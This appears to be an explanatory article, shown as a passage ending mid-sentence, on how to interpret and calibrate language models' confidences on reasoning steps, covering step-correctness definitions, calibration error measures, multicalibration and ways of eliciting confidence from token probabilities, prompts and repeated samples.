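# Calibration of AI confidence and the multiplication of step-by-step probabilities

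## What a confidence on a reasoning step says

People usually work through a hard question in steps. A proof goes line by line, and a diagnosis goes from symptoms to tests to a disease. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do much the same when they write out their reasoning before an answer. A series of steps that leads to a conclusion is called a chain. A person or a model can attach a confidence to each step, a number from 0 to 1 that stands for the probability that the step is right.

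Suppose a model answers a question in ten steps and gives each a confidence of 0.95. The person who asked wants a single confidence for the conclusion so she can make a decision. She could use 0.95, because no step has a lower confidence. She could multiply the ten confidences, which gives about 0.60. Or she could decline to name a number, because the confidences for the steps may not be enough to determine one for the conclusion. The choice matters because someone who would sign a contract at 0.95 might refuse to sign at 0.60. She can't choose until she knows what each 0.95 refers to.

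### Joint, marginal and conditional probability

A table of 200 people can show the difference between marginal, joint and conditional probability. MacEwan University's textbook page *Contingency Table* sorts them by whether they smoke and whether they have breast cancer. Forty have cancer, so the marginal probability of cancer is 40/200, or 0.2. A marginal probability ignores everything else known about the person, and is named after the totals in the table's margin. Ten people both smoke and have cancer, so the joint probability of smoking and having cancer is 10/200, or 0.05. The conditional probability of cancer given smoking counts only the 30 smokers, 10 of whom have cancer, so it is about 0.33.

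Two events are independent when learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Their joint probability then equals the product of their marginal probabilities. In the table, smoking and cancer are not independent, because the product is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 but the joint probability is 0.05.

The same words apply to steps. Here are 400 invented chains of two steps each, which a grader has marked:

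| | Step 2 right | Step 2 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 right | 372 | 8 | 380 |
| Step 1 wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 380 | 20 | 400 |

Each step is right in 380 of the 400 chains, a marginal probability of 0.95. Both steps are right in 372 chains, a joint probability of 0.93. If the steps were independent, the expected count would be 361, or about 0.90. The actual count is higher because errors cluster. The second step is right in 372 of the 380 chains where the first is right (0.98), but in only 8 of the 20 where the first is wrong (0.40). So "the probability that step 2 is right" has at least two correct values here, 0.95 if nothing is known about step 1 and 0.98 if step 1 is assumed to be right. A model grading its own second step has the first in its context, and if it reports only "0.95", a reader can't tell which of the two probabilities is meant.

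The marginal probabilities of two steps alone do not determine their joint probability, which is the probability that both succeed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a fair coin. If both steps succeed exactly when the coin lands heads, each has a marginal probability of one half, and the joint probability is also one half. If step 1 succeeds exactly on heads and step 2 exactly on tails, the marginal probabilities are still one half, but the joint probability is zero.

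In a chain of three or more steps, the steps may not be fully independent even if every two of them are. For example, suppose two fair coins are tossed. Step 1 is right when the first lands heads, step 2 when the second lands heads, and step 3 when the two coins match. Any two of these steps are independent, but all three are right whenever both coins land heads. That has probability 1/4, while multiplying the three individual probabilities of 1/2 gives 1/8. For ten steps to be fully independent, the product rule has to hold for every group of two or more steps, and there are 1,013 such groups. Nobody checks them all, so in practice independence is an assumption about how the errors arise.

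### Estimates and lower bounds

The owner of the ten-step chain might want an estimate of the true value, which can be too high or too low, or a lower bound, which is guaranteed to be no higher than the true value.

NIST (2020), the US standards institute, explains in a technical note on instrument performance that analysts usually calculate a point estimate and confidence bounds from test data, then use them to decide whether the instrument passes. The same reasoning applies to a model's steps. If a grader checks 100 steps and finds 95 right, the estimated success rate is 0.95. But a model with a true rate of 0.92 could do that well by luck, and a standard one-sided lower bound at the 95 percent level is about 0.90. The 95 percent level means that over many such tests, at most one bound in twenty will be above the true rate. Other bounds follow from arithmetic alone and carry no sampling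 risk, provided their inputs are correct.

The same figure can be a good estimate but a bad lower bound, or the reverse. Suppose the owner settles on 0.60 for her conclusion. If conclusions of this kind are true 80 percent of the time, 0.60 is a poor estimate but a sound lower bound. If they are true 55 percent of the time, it is a fair estimate but a false lower bound. Zero is always a sound lower bound, but it is useless because no probability can be below zero.

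### Three meanings of a correct step

So far the word "right" has gone unexamined, and researchers who grade reasoning do not agree on it. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, survey the field and call its terminology "highly unstandardized". Their own scheme has four criteria, one of which, coherence, concerns whether the earlier lines have prepared the reader for a step. The other three correspond roughly to three different events to which a confidence could refer:

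- The step follows from the lines before it, even if those lines are wrong.
- The step is true.
- The chain can still reach a correct end from here.

A short derivation pulls them apart. A school buys 4 crates of 15 apples, throws out 10 bruised ones and divides the rest equally among 5 classes. How many apples does each class get? The correct working runs 60, 50, 10. A solver slips on the first line:

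| Line | Follows from what comes before? | True? | Correct end still within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 4 × 15 = 50, so the school has 50 apples. | No | No | Yes, if a later line redoes the multiplication |
| 2. 50 − 10 = 40, so 40 apples are left. | Yes | No | Yes, on the same condition |
| 3. 40 ÷ 5 = 8, so each class gets 8. | Yes | No | No, if the chain stops here |

Line 2 is a valid inference and its subtraction is correct, but its claim about the apples is false. A model with perfect insight into its own work could therefore give the line 0.99 for whether it follows and 0.01 for whether it is true. Its confidence that the solution will still end at 10 would depend on how often the solver goes back and checks. If line 3 had read "40 ÷ 5 = 10, so each class gets 10", it would not have followed, but its claim that each class gets 10 would have been true, and the chain would have reached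 the correct answer.

Facts produce the same split as arithmetic. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that puts the population of Texas at 39.53 million and that of California at 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas is bigger. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the paper's annotators still mark the comparison as logically correct, because they judge logic on the assumption that all the stated facts are true and judge the facts in a separate task. Even with this division, the annotators often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they reached 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for logic. A step's confidence is therefore about a judgment that careful human graders cannot always agree on.

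#### Whether the step follows

This meaning is strictest in formal logic. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) covers derivations written by people. Each step is translated into a logical formula and passes if the premises it cites entail it. A derivation can establish its final target and still contain steps that fail this check. A step may also fail because the translation is wrong, even if the reasoner made no mistake.

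Grading schemes differ on how to treat the steps that come after an error. Under the scheme in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025), line 1 of the apple problem is a native error, meaning that the line itself is wrong. Lines 2 and 3 are accumulation errors, which are valid in isolation but built on a wrong premise. Jacovi and colleagues leave the logical correctness of a step undefined if it comes after an illogical one. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as wrong if it is false or does not follow, and also treats the correctness of steps after an error as ill-defined. It therefore labels prefixes, each of which runs from the start of the chain to a given line. A prefix is correct only if it contains no error, so all three prefixes of the apple derivation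 are wrong. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids the same problem by recording only the position of the first wrong step.

The prefix convention changes what the owner should do with her ten numbers. If the 0.95 on step 10 means "everything up to and including this step is right", it is already a joint probability for the whole chain, and she doesn't need to multiply it by the others. If the same 0.95 means "this step is right, given that the nine before it are", it covers only step 10, and she has to multiply all ten numbers to get the probability for the chain.

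#### Whether a correct end is still within reach

Most of the work on this third meaning comes from research on process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. Human labels for this training are expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids them by defining the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A language model finishes a partial solution several times, and the system compares the final answers with the known one. The "soft" label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, and the "hard" label is 1 if any of them does. Suppose three of eight continuations correct the slip in line 1 of the apple problem and finish at 10. Line 1 then gets a soft label of 0.375 and a hard label of 1, even though it states a false product.

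Wang and colleagues defend the definition on the grounds that the purpose of reasoning is to reach a well-founded result, though they concede that the labels contain some noise. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, object that whether a step is correct should not depend on who continues from it. A bad step can score high because a strong solver repairs it, and a good step can score low because a weak solver makes mistakes later. When they used seven different models to write the continuations, hard labels agreed with human judgments on only 61 to 67 percent of steps. Discarding continuations that succeeded by revising the step helped, but agreement stayed between 67 and 71 percent even with the larger of two models as judge, so repaired mistakes explain only part of the discrepancy. Such a score is therefore often wrong when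 read as the probability that a step is true.

The same score makes sense as a forecast of the final answer. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines it as the probability that the final answer is correct, given the problem and the steps so far. Under this definition, the owner's last 0.95 is already the probability that the conclusion is correct. The nine scores before it are earlier forecasts of the same event, so multiplying all ten would count the same risk ten times.

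Some labels mix truth with reachability. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first "major mistake" in a solution, defined as a step whose information was incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Every step from that mistake onward received the label "incorrect". A model trained on these labels therefore gives scores that measure neither truth alone nor reachability alone.

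Lin and colleagues treat the choice of step label as a modeling decision between two options, each with a drawback. A step succeeds under a local label if it achieves its own immediate goal, and under a survival label if the run so far can still end well. A grader can often check a local goal immediately, but a run can meet one local goal in a way that makes the next unachievable. The survival label rules this out by definition, but nobody can observe it during the run because it depends on steps that haven't happened yet. In what follows, a step in the ten-step chain is "right" in the local sense, as a property of the step itself, unless a source is noted as meaning something else.

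### From the steps to the conclusion

Chain reliability is the probability that every step in the chain is right. Conclusion reliability is the probability that the conclusion is true, whether or not every step is right. If a solver makes two mistakes that cancel out and still reaches the correct answer of 10 apples, the result counts toward conclusion reliability but not chain reliability.

The owner of the ten-step chain can now ask more specific questions. What would it mean for her model's 0.95 to be calibrated, that is, to match how often such steps turn out right, and how could she test this on answers the model has already given? What must be true of the ten steps and their numbers for the product to be a fair estimate for the whole chain, or even a safe lower bound? And how far does a figure for the chain also apply to the conclusion, which is what she asked about?

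## Formal definitions of calibration

The owner of the ten-step chain can take a confidence of 0.95 at face value only if such confidences match the facts over many cases. Let c be the confidence and let Y record the outcome, with Y = 1 if the step or answer is right and Y = 0 if it is wrong. The confidences are perfectly calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, for every value p that the model ever gives.

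If a calibrated model assigns a probability of 0.95 to 1,000 steps and 0.70 to another 200, about 950 of the first group and about 140 of the second should be correct. The condition applies to each probability separately, so underconfidence at 0.70 does not offset overconfidence at 0.95.

The standard of calibration comes from weather forecasting. One dry day can't refute a forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain, but a long record of dry days after such forecasts can. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) credits the statistician Philip Dawid with proposing calibration as a desirable property of probability forecasts, meaning that it should rain on 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast. Lin and colleagues match their definition for language models to Dawid's 1982 "well-calibrated forecaster" and also cite Glenn Brier's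 1950 work on forecasts.

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) points out that two calibrated forecasters can give different chances of rain for tomorrow, such as 60 and 30 percent, because each groups tomorrow with different days. Similarly, a calibrated model's 0.95 describes the whole group of steps to which it gives that probability. Someone who knew more about one of those steps might reasonably give it a very different probability.

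### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster who gives the overall average every time is perfectly calibrated. If it rains on 30 percent of days, "30 percent" every morning meets the definition and helps nobody decide when to carry an umbrella. Here are two invented models that grade the same 1,000 steps:

| | Confidence | Steps | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 1,000 | 950 |
| Model B | 1.00 | 900 | 900 |
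| | 0.50 | 100 | 50 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. With Model B, the owner has to check only 100 steps for errors, instead of all 1,000 with Model A. Model A also gives every ten-step chain the same product, 0.60, so she can't use it to decide which of her chains to distrust.

Model B has better discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right step has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Model A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and Model B scores about 0.97. Good discrimination is no evidence of good calibration, or vice versa. For example, halving all of Model B's confidences would leave its AUROC unchanged but make its calibration very poor.

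### Measuring the distance from perfect calibration

No real model is perfectly calibrated, so researchers need a measure of how far it falls short. The most popular is the expected calibration error, or ECE. In its population form, which covers all the cases the model could meet and not just a sample of them, it is

ECE = E[ |P(Y = 1 | c) − c| ],

where E is the average over the confidences the model gives. Suppose a model gives 0.95 to 80 percent of its steps and is right on 90 percent of those. It gives 0.70 to the other 20 percent and is right on 80 percent of them. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. Its average confidence (0.90) is only 0.02 above its overall accuracy (0.88), because the two errors partly cancel. The absolute value in the formula prevents this.

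A defect of ECE is that a tiny change in confidence can make it jump. Suppose two cases are equally common, one always right and one always wrong, and both get a confidence of 0.5. Half the answers at 0.5 are right, so the ECE is zero. If the confidence rises to 0.5001 for the wrong case and falls to 0.4999 for the right one, the ECE jumps to 0.5001, because every answer at 0.5001 is now wrong and every answer at 0.4999 is right. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025) use these numbers for a rain forecast in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*. A small change in the right direction causes nearly the same jump. Gopalan and Hu lower the confidence of the wrong case and raise that of the right one, so that confidence separates the two perfectly, but the ECE is still just under 0.5. Sorting confidences into bins doesn't reliably fix this, since the estimate in this example can swing between zero and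 almost 0.5 depending on the number of bins.

#### Distance to calibration

A more forgiving approach is to ask how much the confidences would have to change to become calibrated. Jarosław Błasiok and colleagues proposed this measure in 2023 and called it the distance to calibration:

dCE = the minimum of E[ |c − q| ] over all perfectly calibrated sets of confidences q.

In the example, resetting both confidences to 0.5 restores calibration and changes them by an average of 0.0001, so the distance is at most 0.0001. Changing the confidences by an average of 0.01 changes the distance by at most 0.01, so the measure is continuous.

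The difficulty is that a record of confidences and outcomes doesn't determine this distance. An example from Gopalan and Hu, with numbers filled in, has four kinds of question:

| Kind | Share of questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Repaired confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 37.5% | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| B | 10% | 100% | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| C | 10% | 0% | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| D | 40% | 62.5% | 0.625 | 0.625 |

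An auditor who sees only confidences and outcomes finds that half the answers given with confidence 0.375 are right, and so are half of those given with 0.625. She can correct the confidences only by setting them all to 0.5, an average change of 0.125. Someone who also sees the kind of question can correct them by changing only those for B and C, an average change of 0.025. Błasiok and colleagues therefore defined a lower distance and an upper distance, the smallest and largest true distances compatible with the observed confidences and outcomes.

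#### Smooth calibration error

The smooth calibration error, which Sham Kakade and Dean Foster introduced in 2008, needs only the record:

smCE = the maximum of E[ w(c) · (Y − c) ] over all smooth weightings w.

A weighting assigns each confidence a number between −1 and 1, which an auditor chooses to expose as much error as possible. A weighting is "smooth" if the weights of any two confidences differ by no more than the confidences themselves do. Without this restriction, the maximum error would be the ECE. In the two-case example, an unrestricted auditor assigns +1 to 0.4999 and −1 to 0.5001 and gets an error of 0.5001. Smooth weights can differ by only 0.0002 here, so the auditor gets an error of about 0.00005.

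Gopalan and Hu set out how these measures relate:

½ smCE ≤ lower distance ≤ dCE ≤ upper distance ≤ ECE

lower distance ≤ 2 smCE

upper distance ≤ 4 × √(lower distance)

The smooth error determines the lower distance to within a factor of two, but it constrains the true distance much less tightly. A smooth error of 0.0002 puts the true distance between 0.0001 and 0.08, and an error of 0.02 puts it between 0.01 and 0.8.

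### Estimation, hardness and truthfulness

Qiao (2026) proved in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* that computing the true calibration distance exactly is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on all large instances. An efficient algorithm exists when every case has the same weight and a fixed outcome, as in a log of graded answers, though its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of cases.

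Estimating the distance for the whole population from a sample is harder. Qiao shows that about 1/ε³ samples, up to a constant, keep the measured distance from exceeding the true one by more than ε. Ensuring that the measured distance isn't too far below the true one takes a sample that grows with the number of possible cases, and a language model can be asked an endless variety of questions. A low measured distance therefore gives a buyer little assurance, since the model may still be badly calibrated. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that estimating the upper distance better than a quadratic approximation also takes more samples as the number of distinct confidences grows. The smooth error avoids these problems, since about 1/ε² samples are enough to estimate it to within ε.

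For a fixed log, the lower distance can often be used in place of the exact one. It is easier to compute because it allows a repair to split a single answer between several new confidences, but this can also make it smaller than the exact distance. Wang and Yang (2026) show in *Sharp Integrality Gaps in Calibration Distance* that this shortfall, summed over T answers, is at most 41 times the cube root of T. Per answer, that limit is about 0.004 for a million answers but 0.41 for a thousand, which is too large to be useful. They also show that the sum is never more than the number of distinct confidences, so a model that uses only ten values over a thousand answers has a shortfall of at most 0.01 per answer.

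A calibration measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the real probabilities gets the lowest expected error by reporting them. The usual measures are not truthful. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the real probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster almost never gives the same number twice, so the sample ECE compares each forecast with a single outcome, 0 or 1, and is at least 1/3 however large the sample. If the forecaster always answers 0.5 instead, the error shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. The distance measures and the smooth error have a milder version of this problem, because replacing every forecast with the average forecast never raises the measured error. A developer who chooses between models on calibration error alone may therefore pick the less informative one.

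Their remedy is the averaged two-bin calibration error. It splits the range from 0 to 1 at a random point q, adds up c − Y on each side, squares the two sums and divides their total by T². The final figure is the average over all positions of q:

The averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB) groups T predictions by whether their confidence c is below a random threshold q, then compares confidence with the outcome Y (1 if the prediction was correct, 0 if not) in each group: ATB = E over q of [ (sum of c − Y where c < q)² + (sum of c − Y where c ≥ q)² ] / T².

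Its expected value has two parts. The first is the same formula with the real probabilities in place of the outcomes, and it is zero for an honest forecaster. The second is the random variation of the outcomes, which forecasts can't change, so honest forecasting minimizes the total. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to questions with more than two possible outcomes.

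This works for a batch of forecasts made all at once. If the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast, she can use easy cases to offset earlier errors. Suppose 100 days are coin flips between rain and sun, the next 100 are certain to be dry and the last 100 are certain to be wet. It rains on 53 of the coin-flip days. An honest forecaster has an ECE of 0.01, since she is off by 0.03 on a third of the days. A strategic forecaster also forecasts 50 percent on six of the dry days. It then rains on 53 of the 106 days with that forecast, so her ECE is zero. Gokul and colleagues prove that in this setting no measure can be exactly truthful and still distinguish calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones as the record grows. They also construct measures under which the gain from lying is vanishingly small.

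### Calibration within groups

Every measure so far averages over all cases, so errors in different kinds of case can offset one another. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found an example in a language model's answers on computer security. Among answers with a confidence between 70 and 80 percent, the average confidence was 76.1 percent and 74.7 percent were right. But where the model had weighed several plausible answers in its written reasoning, only 50.0 percent were right, compared with 90.6 percent of the rest, even though confidence was almost the same in both groups.

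Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within every group on a chosen list, and the groups may overlap. Fedorova and colleagues measure the error in a group g by

K(g) = Σ over v of P(c = v | g) × (v − P(Y = 1 | c = v, g))²

and require K(g) ≤ α / P(g) for every group, where α is a tolerance and P(g) is the group's share of all cases. Small groups get more slack. With α = 0.0001, a group that makes up half the cases may have a typical gap of about 0.014 between confidence and accuracy, while a group of one percent may have a gap of 0.1. Someone whose questions fall in a rare group should therefore ask for that group's own figure.

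The usual algorithm for achieving multicalibration finds the combination of group and confidence value where the mismatch matters most, replaces the confidence there with the observed accuracy, and repeats until every group passes. Fedorova and colleagues applied this method to the open model Qwen3-8B on four question-answering benchmarks. They supplemented topic groups with groups based on the written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. This lowered the Brier score, an average squared error, by 4.5 to 15.0 percent compared with topic groups alone. They also proved that extra groups can reduce the error only if they carry information about the model's mistakes that the existing groups don't.

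Predictions can also be grouped by language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports systematic differences in calibration between English and other languages, across eight model families and more than 100 languages. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a multicalibration system that improved ECE for 86.0 percent of more than 120 models on a company's internal platform.

For a chain, calibration is especially important among steps whose predecessors are all correct. Within that group, calibration means that confidence matches the conditional step probability, measured as 0.98 in the table of 400 chains. Ordinary calibration only requires confidence to match the unconditional probability, 0.95.

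### Calibration for decision-makers

The owner wants a confidence to help her decide whether to sign. Suppose the contract earns her $1,000 if the conclusion is true and costs her $9,000 if it is false. She breaks even at a probability of 0.9, so she should sign at 0.95 and refuse at 0.60. Gopalan and Hu show that if the confidences are perfectly calibrated, no rule that uses only the stated number does better on average than treating that number as the true probability. They also prove the converse, that only calibrated confidences have this property for every possible decision.

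Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu turned this into a measure in 2024. For a decision with payoff u, which depends on the action and the outcome, the loss from trusting the confidences is

loss(u) = the maximum over rules s of E[u(s(c), Y)] − E[u(b(c), Y)],

where b is the rule that takes each confidence at face value. The calibration decision loss, or CDL, is the largest such loss over all decisions whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. It satisfies

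ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

The rain forecasts of 50.01 and 49.99 percent come close to the upper limit. A person who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50 percent makes the wrong choice every day. If she earns 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one, reversing her rule would raise her earnings from 0 to 1 a day. The CDL is therefore 1, about twice the ECE, even though the distance to calibration is at most 0.0001.

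Models with the same ECE of 0.05 can do very different amounts of harm. A model that always answers 0.50 when the truth is 0.55 has a CDL of 0.10, because someone facing an even bet takes the wrong side every time. If a model's confidences are instead spread evenly from 0.05 to 1 and each is 0.05 too high, the CDL is below 0.003. Any one decision then goes wrong only when the confidence is just above its break-even point, where the right and wrong choices have almost the same expected payoff.

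The CDL can't be tested directly from a sample. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) consider a model with perfectly calibrated confidences spread between 1/3 and 2/3. In any finite sample, almost every confidence is unique, so someone with hindsight could match each one to its own outcome. The measured loss is therefore at least 1/9 whatever the sample size, although the true loss is zero. They prove that no measure can both protect people who act on a model's exact confidences and reliably shrink to zero on samples from a calibrated model.

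They address this by changing how people use the confidence values. If the decision-maker first rounds each value to a suitable precision, many cases share the same value, and one can estimate from the sample how often those cases turn out right. Their new measure, the soft-binned calibration decision loss, bounds the loss of a decision-maker who rounds this way, and its sampling error is close to the smallest possible.

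Adding random noise has a similar effect, because it mixes up cases with nearly equal confidences, such as 0.5001 and 0.4999. Hartline and colleagues, in the paper with the rain forecasts, show that suitable noise turns a distance to calibration of ε into an ECE and a CDL of order √ε. Without a step like this, a low smooth error does not protect a decision-maker. Gopalan and colleagues construct confidences with arbitrarily small smooth error where a decision-maker who trusts the numbers loses 1 on average, but would lose nothing if she interpreted the same numbers differently.

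Someone who faces only one kind of decision may not need a calibration guarantee that covers every kind. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) proposes measuring calibration error relative to the user's own utility function.

### Steps and whole runs

Lin and colleagues define calibration twice for a model that works in steps. Let Y_t be 1 if step t is right and c_t be its confidence. Step-level calibration means

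P(Y_t = 1 | c_t = p) = p, for every value p that c_t takes.

The ordinary definition of calibration, applied to step t, implies that the average confidence at that step equals the marginal probability that the step is right. It doesn't require the confidence in any one chain to equal that probability.

For the run as a whole, let Y be 1 if the task succeeds, and let R_t be the model's estimate of the chance of success after step t, given everything that has happened so far. Trajectory-level calibration means

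P(Y = 1 | R_t = r) = r, for every value r and at every checkpoint t separately,

where the probability at checkpoint t covers only the runs that get that far. The word "separately" does a lot of work. Suppose 100 runs reach the first checkpoint, where the model puts each one's chance at 0.5, and 60 of them succeed. Half the runs finish early, and 50 reach the eighth checkpoint. The model again puts each at 0.5, but only 15 of these succeed. Pooled together, 75 of the 150 estimates precede a success, exactly half, and the model looks perfectly calibrated. In fact it is 0.10 too low at the first checkpoint and 0.20 too high at the eighth. A person deciding whether to let a long run continue would be relying on the estimate that is 0.20 too high.

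In this definition, the criterion for success comes from the task, not from the individual steps. When the task is to reach a true conclusion, R_t therefore estimates conclusion reliability, not chain reliability. Step-level calibration does not imply trajectory-level calibration, as the coin example in the previous section suggests.

### Which definition to ask for

The owner will act on one number for one conclusion, so she should ask for trajectory-level calibration of that number. Among finished chains to which the model gives about 0.60, about 60 percent should reach a true conclusion. Evidence that the model's individual steps are calibrated doesn't show that its final number is.

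She should ask for the result on cases like hers, such as contracts in her language and field, because a good overall average can include a group where half the confident answers are wrong. The result should also use confidences rounded as coarsely as she will round them when she decides. The calibration error of the exact decimals may be impossible to measure, and a low smooth calibration error gives her little assurance if she acts on those decimals. She also needs a measure of discrimination, because a model could pass all of these tests by giving every contract in her field the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy there.

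If the seller can offer only step confidences and she plans to multiply them, she needs calibration among steps whose predecessors are all right.

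## Getting step confidences from a language model

So far the owner of the ten-step chain has taken her ten values of 0.95 as given. But a language model writes text, so someone has to choose how to get a number from that text or from the computation behind it. This table lists four common sources. Its access and cost entries for the first three follow Lin and colleagues.

| Source | Access needed | Extra cost for a ten-step chain | Event the number refers to |
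|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's output probabilities | Almost none | The model writes these exact words |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few words per step | Whatever the prompt asks about |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | 100 short generations, at ten per step | The model produces the same step or answer again |
| Separate grader | The text of the steps and a trained grader | One to ten runs of the grader | Usually, that the final answer will be right |

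### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If its reply to a prompt x consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of exactly this reply is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

This multiplication is exact because each factor is conditional on all the text before it, so the tokens don't have to be independent. But the product is the probability of a particular wording, which can be high even when the statement is false. In the apple problem, a solver who has written that the school has 50 apples will almost certainly write "50 − 10 = 40" next. The tokens in that line get probabilities near 1, even though the correct number of apples left is 50.

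A true claim can also have an improbable wording. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that might name the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose these replies have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15. No single reply is above 0.50, but the model names Paris 95 percent of the time. Extra words can also lower a step's probability. If every token has a probability of 0.98, a 40-token step has a probability of 0.45, and an 80-token version of the same claim has 0.20.

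The usual way to correct for length is to take the nth root of the product, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Both versions of the step then score 0.98. An ordinary average also removes the effect of length, but it falls less when a single token has a low probability. If 19 tokens have a probability of 1 and one has 0.1, the average is 0.955 and the geometric mean is 0.89. Neither figure is the probability of any event, so the only way to find out whether it works as a confidence is to test it on graded answers.

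Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, ran such a test with five open models on three sets of mathematical word problems. They averaged either over everything the model wrote, reasoning included, or over the tokens of the final answer alone. These are the expected calibration errors for one model, Llama-3.1-8B:

| Confidence from | GSM8K (82% right) | GSMHard (35% right) |
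|---|---|---|
| All tokens, ordinary average | 0.053 | 0.457 |
| All tokens, geometric mean | 0.117 | 0.320 |
| Answer tokens, ordinary average | 0.166 | 0.622 |
| Answer tokens, geometric mean | 0.165 | 0.615 |

The answer-only errors are close to the model's failure rates, 0.18 and 0.65, as expected if the model gave its final answer a probability near 1 whether or not it was right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar result by noting that the model has usually committed to an answer during its reasoning, so writing it down adds little uncertainty.

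The ordinary average over all tokens had a lower error than either answer-only figure in all 15 combinations of model and problem set, and the geometric mean did in 13. Ma and colleagues found that average token probabilities tend to rise during a correct solution and fall during an incorrect one, so the full text carries some information about correctness.

The level of the score is less informative. A DeepSeek model in the study solved 65, 32 and 73 percent of the problems in the three sets, and the full-text average had errors of 0.253, 0.588 and 0.164. Accuracy and error add up to about 0.90 each time, as they would if the average confidence stayed at 0.90 however hard the problems were. The error on an easy set may therefore be low mostly because the accuracy happened to be close to the model's usual score.

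Graded examples can correct the level of a model's confidence. Ma and colleagues fitted a curve from raw confidence to observed accuracy, and as few as 50 examples often brought a large improvement. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, the error of the answer-only average fell from 0.622 to 0.064. But applying a curve fitted on GSMHard to GSM8K raised the error there by 0.189, so the examples should match both the model and the difficulty of the questions.

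### Asking the model

A model can also judge its own answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, introduced a method called P(True), in which the model is given a question with its proposed answer and classifies the answer as true or false. The confidence is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If these are 0.60 and 0.15, the confidence is 0.80. This is still a token probability, but a single token now stands for the claim that the answer is correct, so the answer's wording and length no longer matter.

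Later results are less uniform. In tests by Ma and colleagues, P(True) had 40 to 75 percent less error than the answer-only average for Meta's two Llama models, but almost the same error for the DeepSeek model and Qwen3-4B. They also found that adding the true-or-false question to the end of the original response, instead of starting a new prompt, gave similar calibration and cut the number of tokens to process by 88 percent.

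The simplest approach is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This became more attractive in 2023, when several groups found that post-training, which turns a text-predicting base model into an assistant, could damage the calibration of token probabilities. Katherine Tian and colleagues found that in models trained on human preferences, stated confidences were often better calibrated than token probabilities. But Lin and colleagues report that stated confidences tend to be high, round and overconfident.

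A prompt that asks a model for its confidence in a step must specify whether it wants the probability that the step follows, that it is true, or that the solution can still end well. It also needs a fine enough scale. A prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten verbal classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", the last of which covers 0.9 to 1.0. That may be precise enough for a single answer, but it is too coarse for ten steps, because ten confidences of 0.91 multiply to 0.39 and ten of 0.99 multiply to 0.90.

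### Agreement among repeated samples

Sampling accounts for different wordings of the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 replies to each question, reduced each to a short answer, and grouped the replies that meant the same thing. The confidence is the share of replies in the largest group, so if 35 of the 50 amount to "Paris", it is 0.70.

Across more than 650 experiments, they found that base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated by this measure, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. They attribute this to how the models are trained. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer 70 percent of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60 percent of the time. It would predict its training text better if it lowered the probability of every phrasing of that answer, and training should make such an easy improvement. But to make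 this correction, the model must have some information about which answer it will give before it writes the first word.

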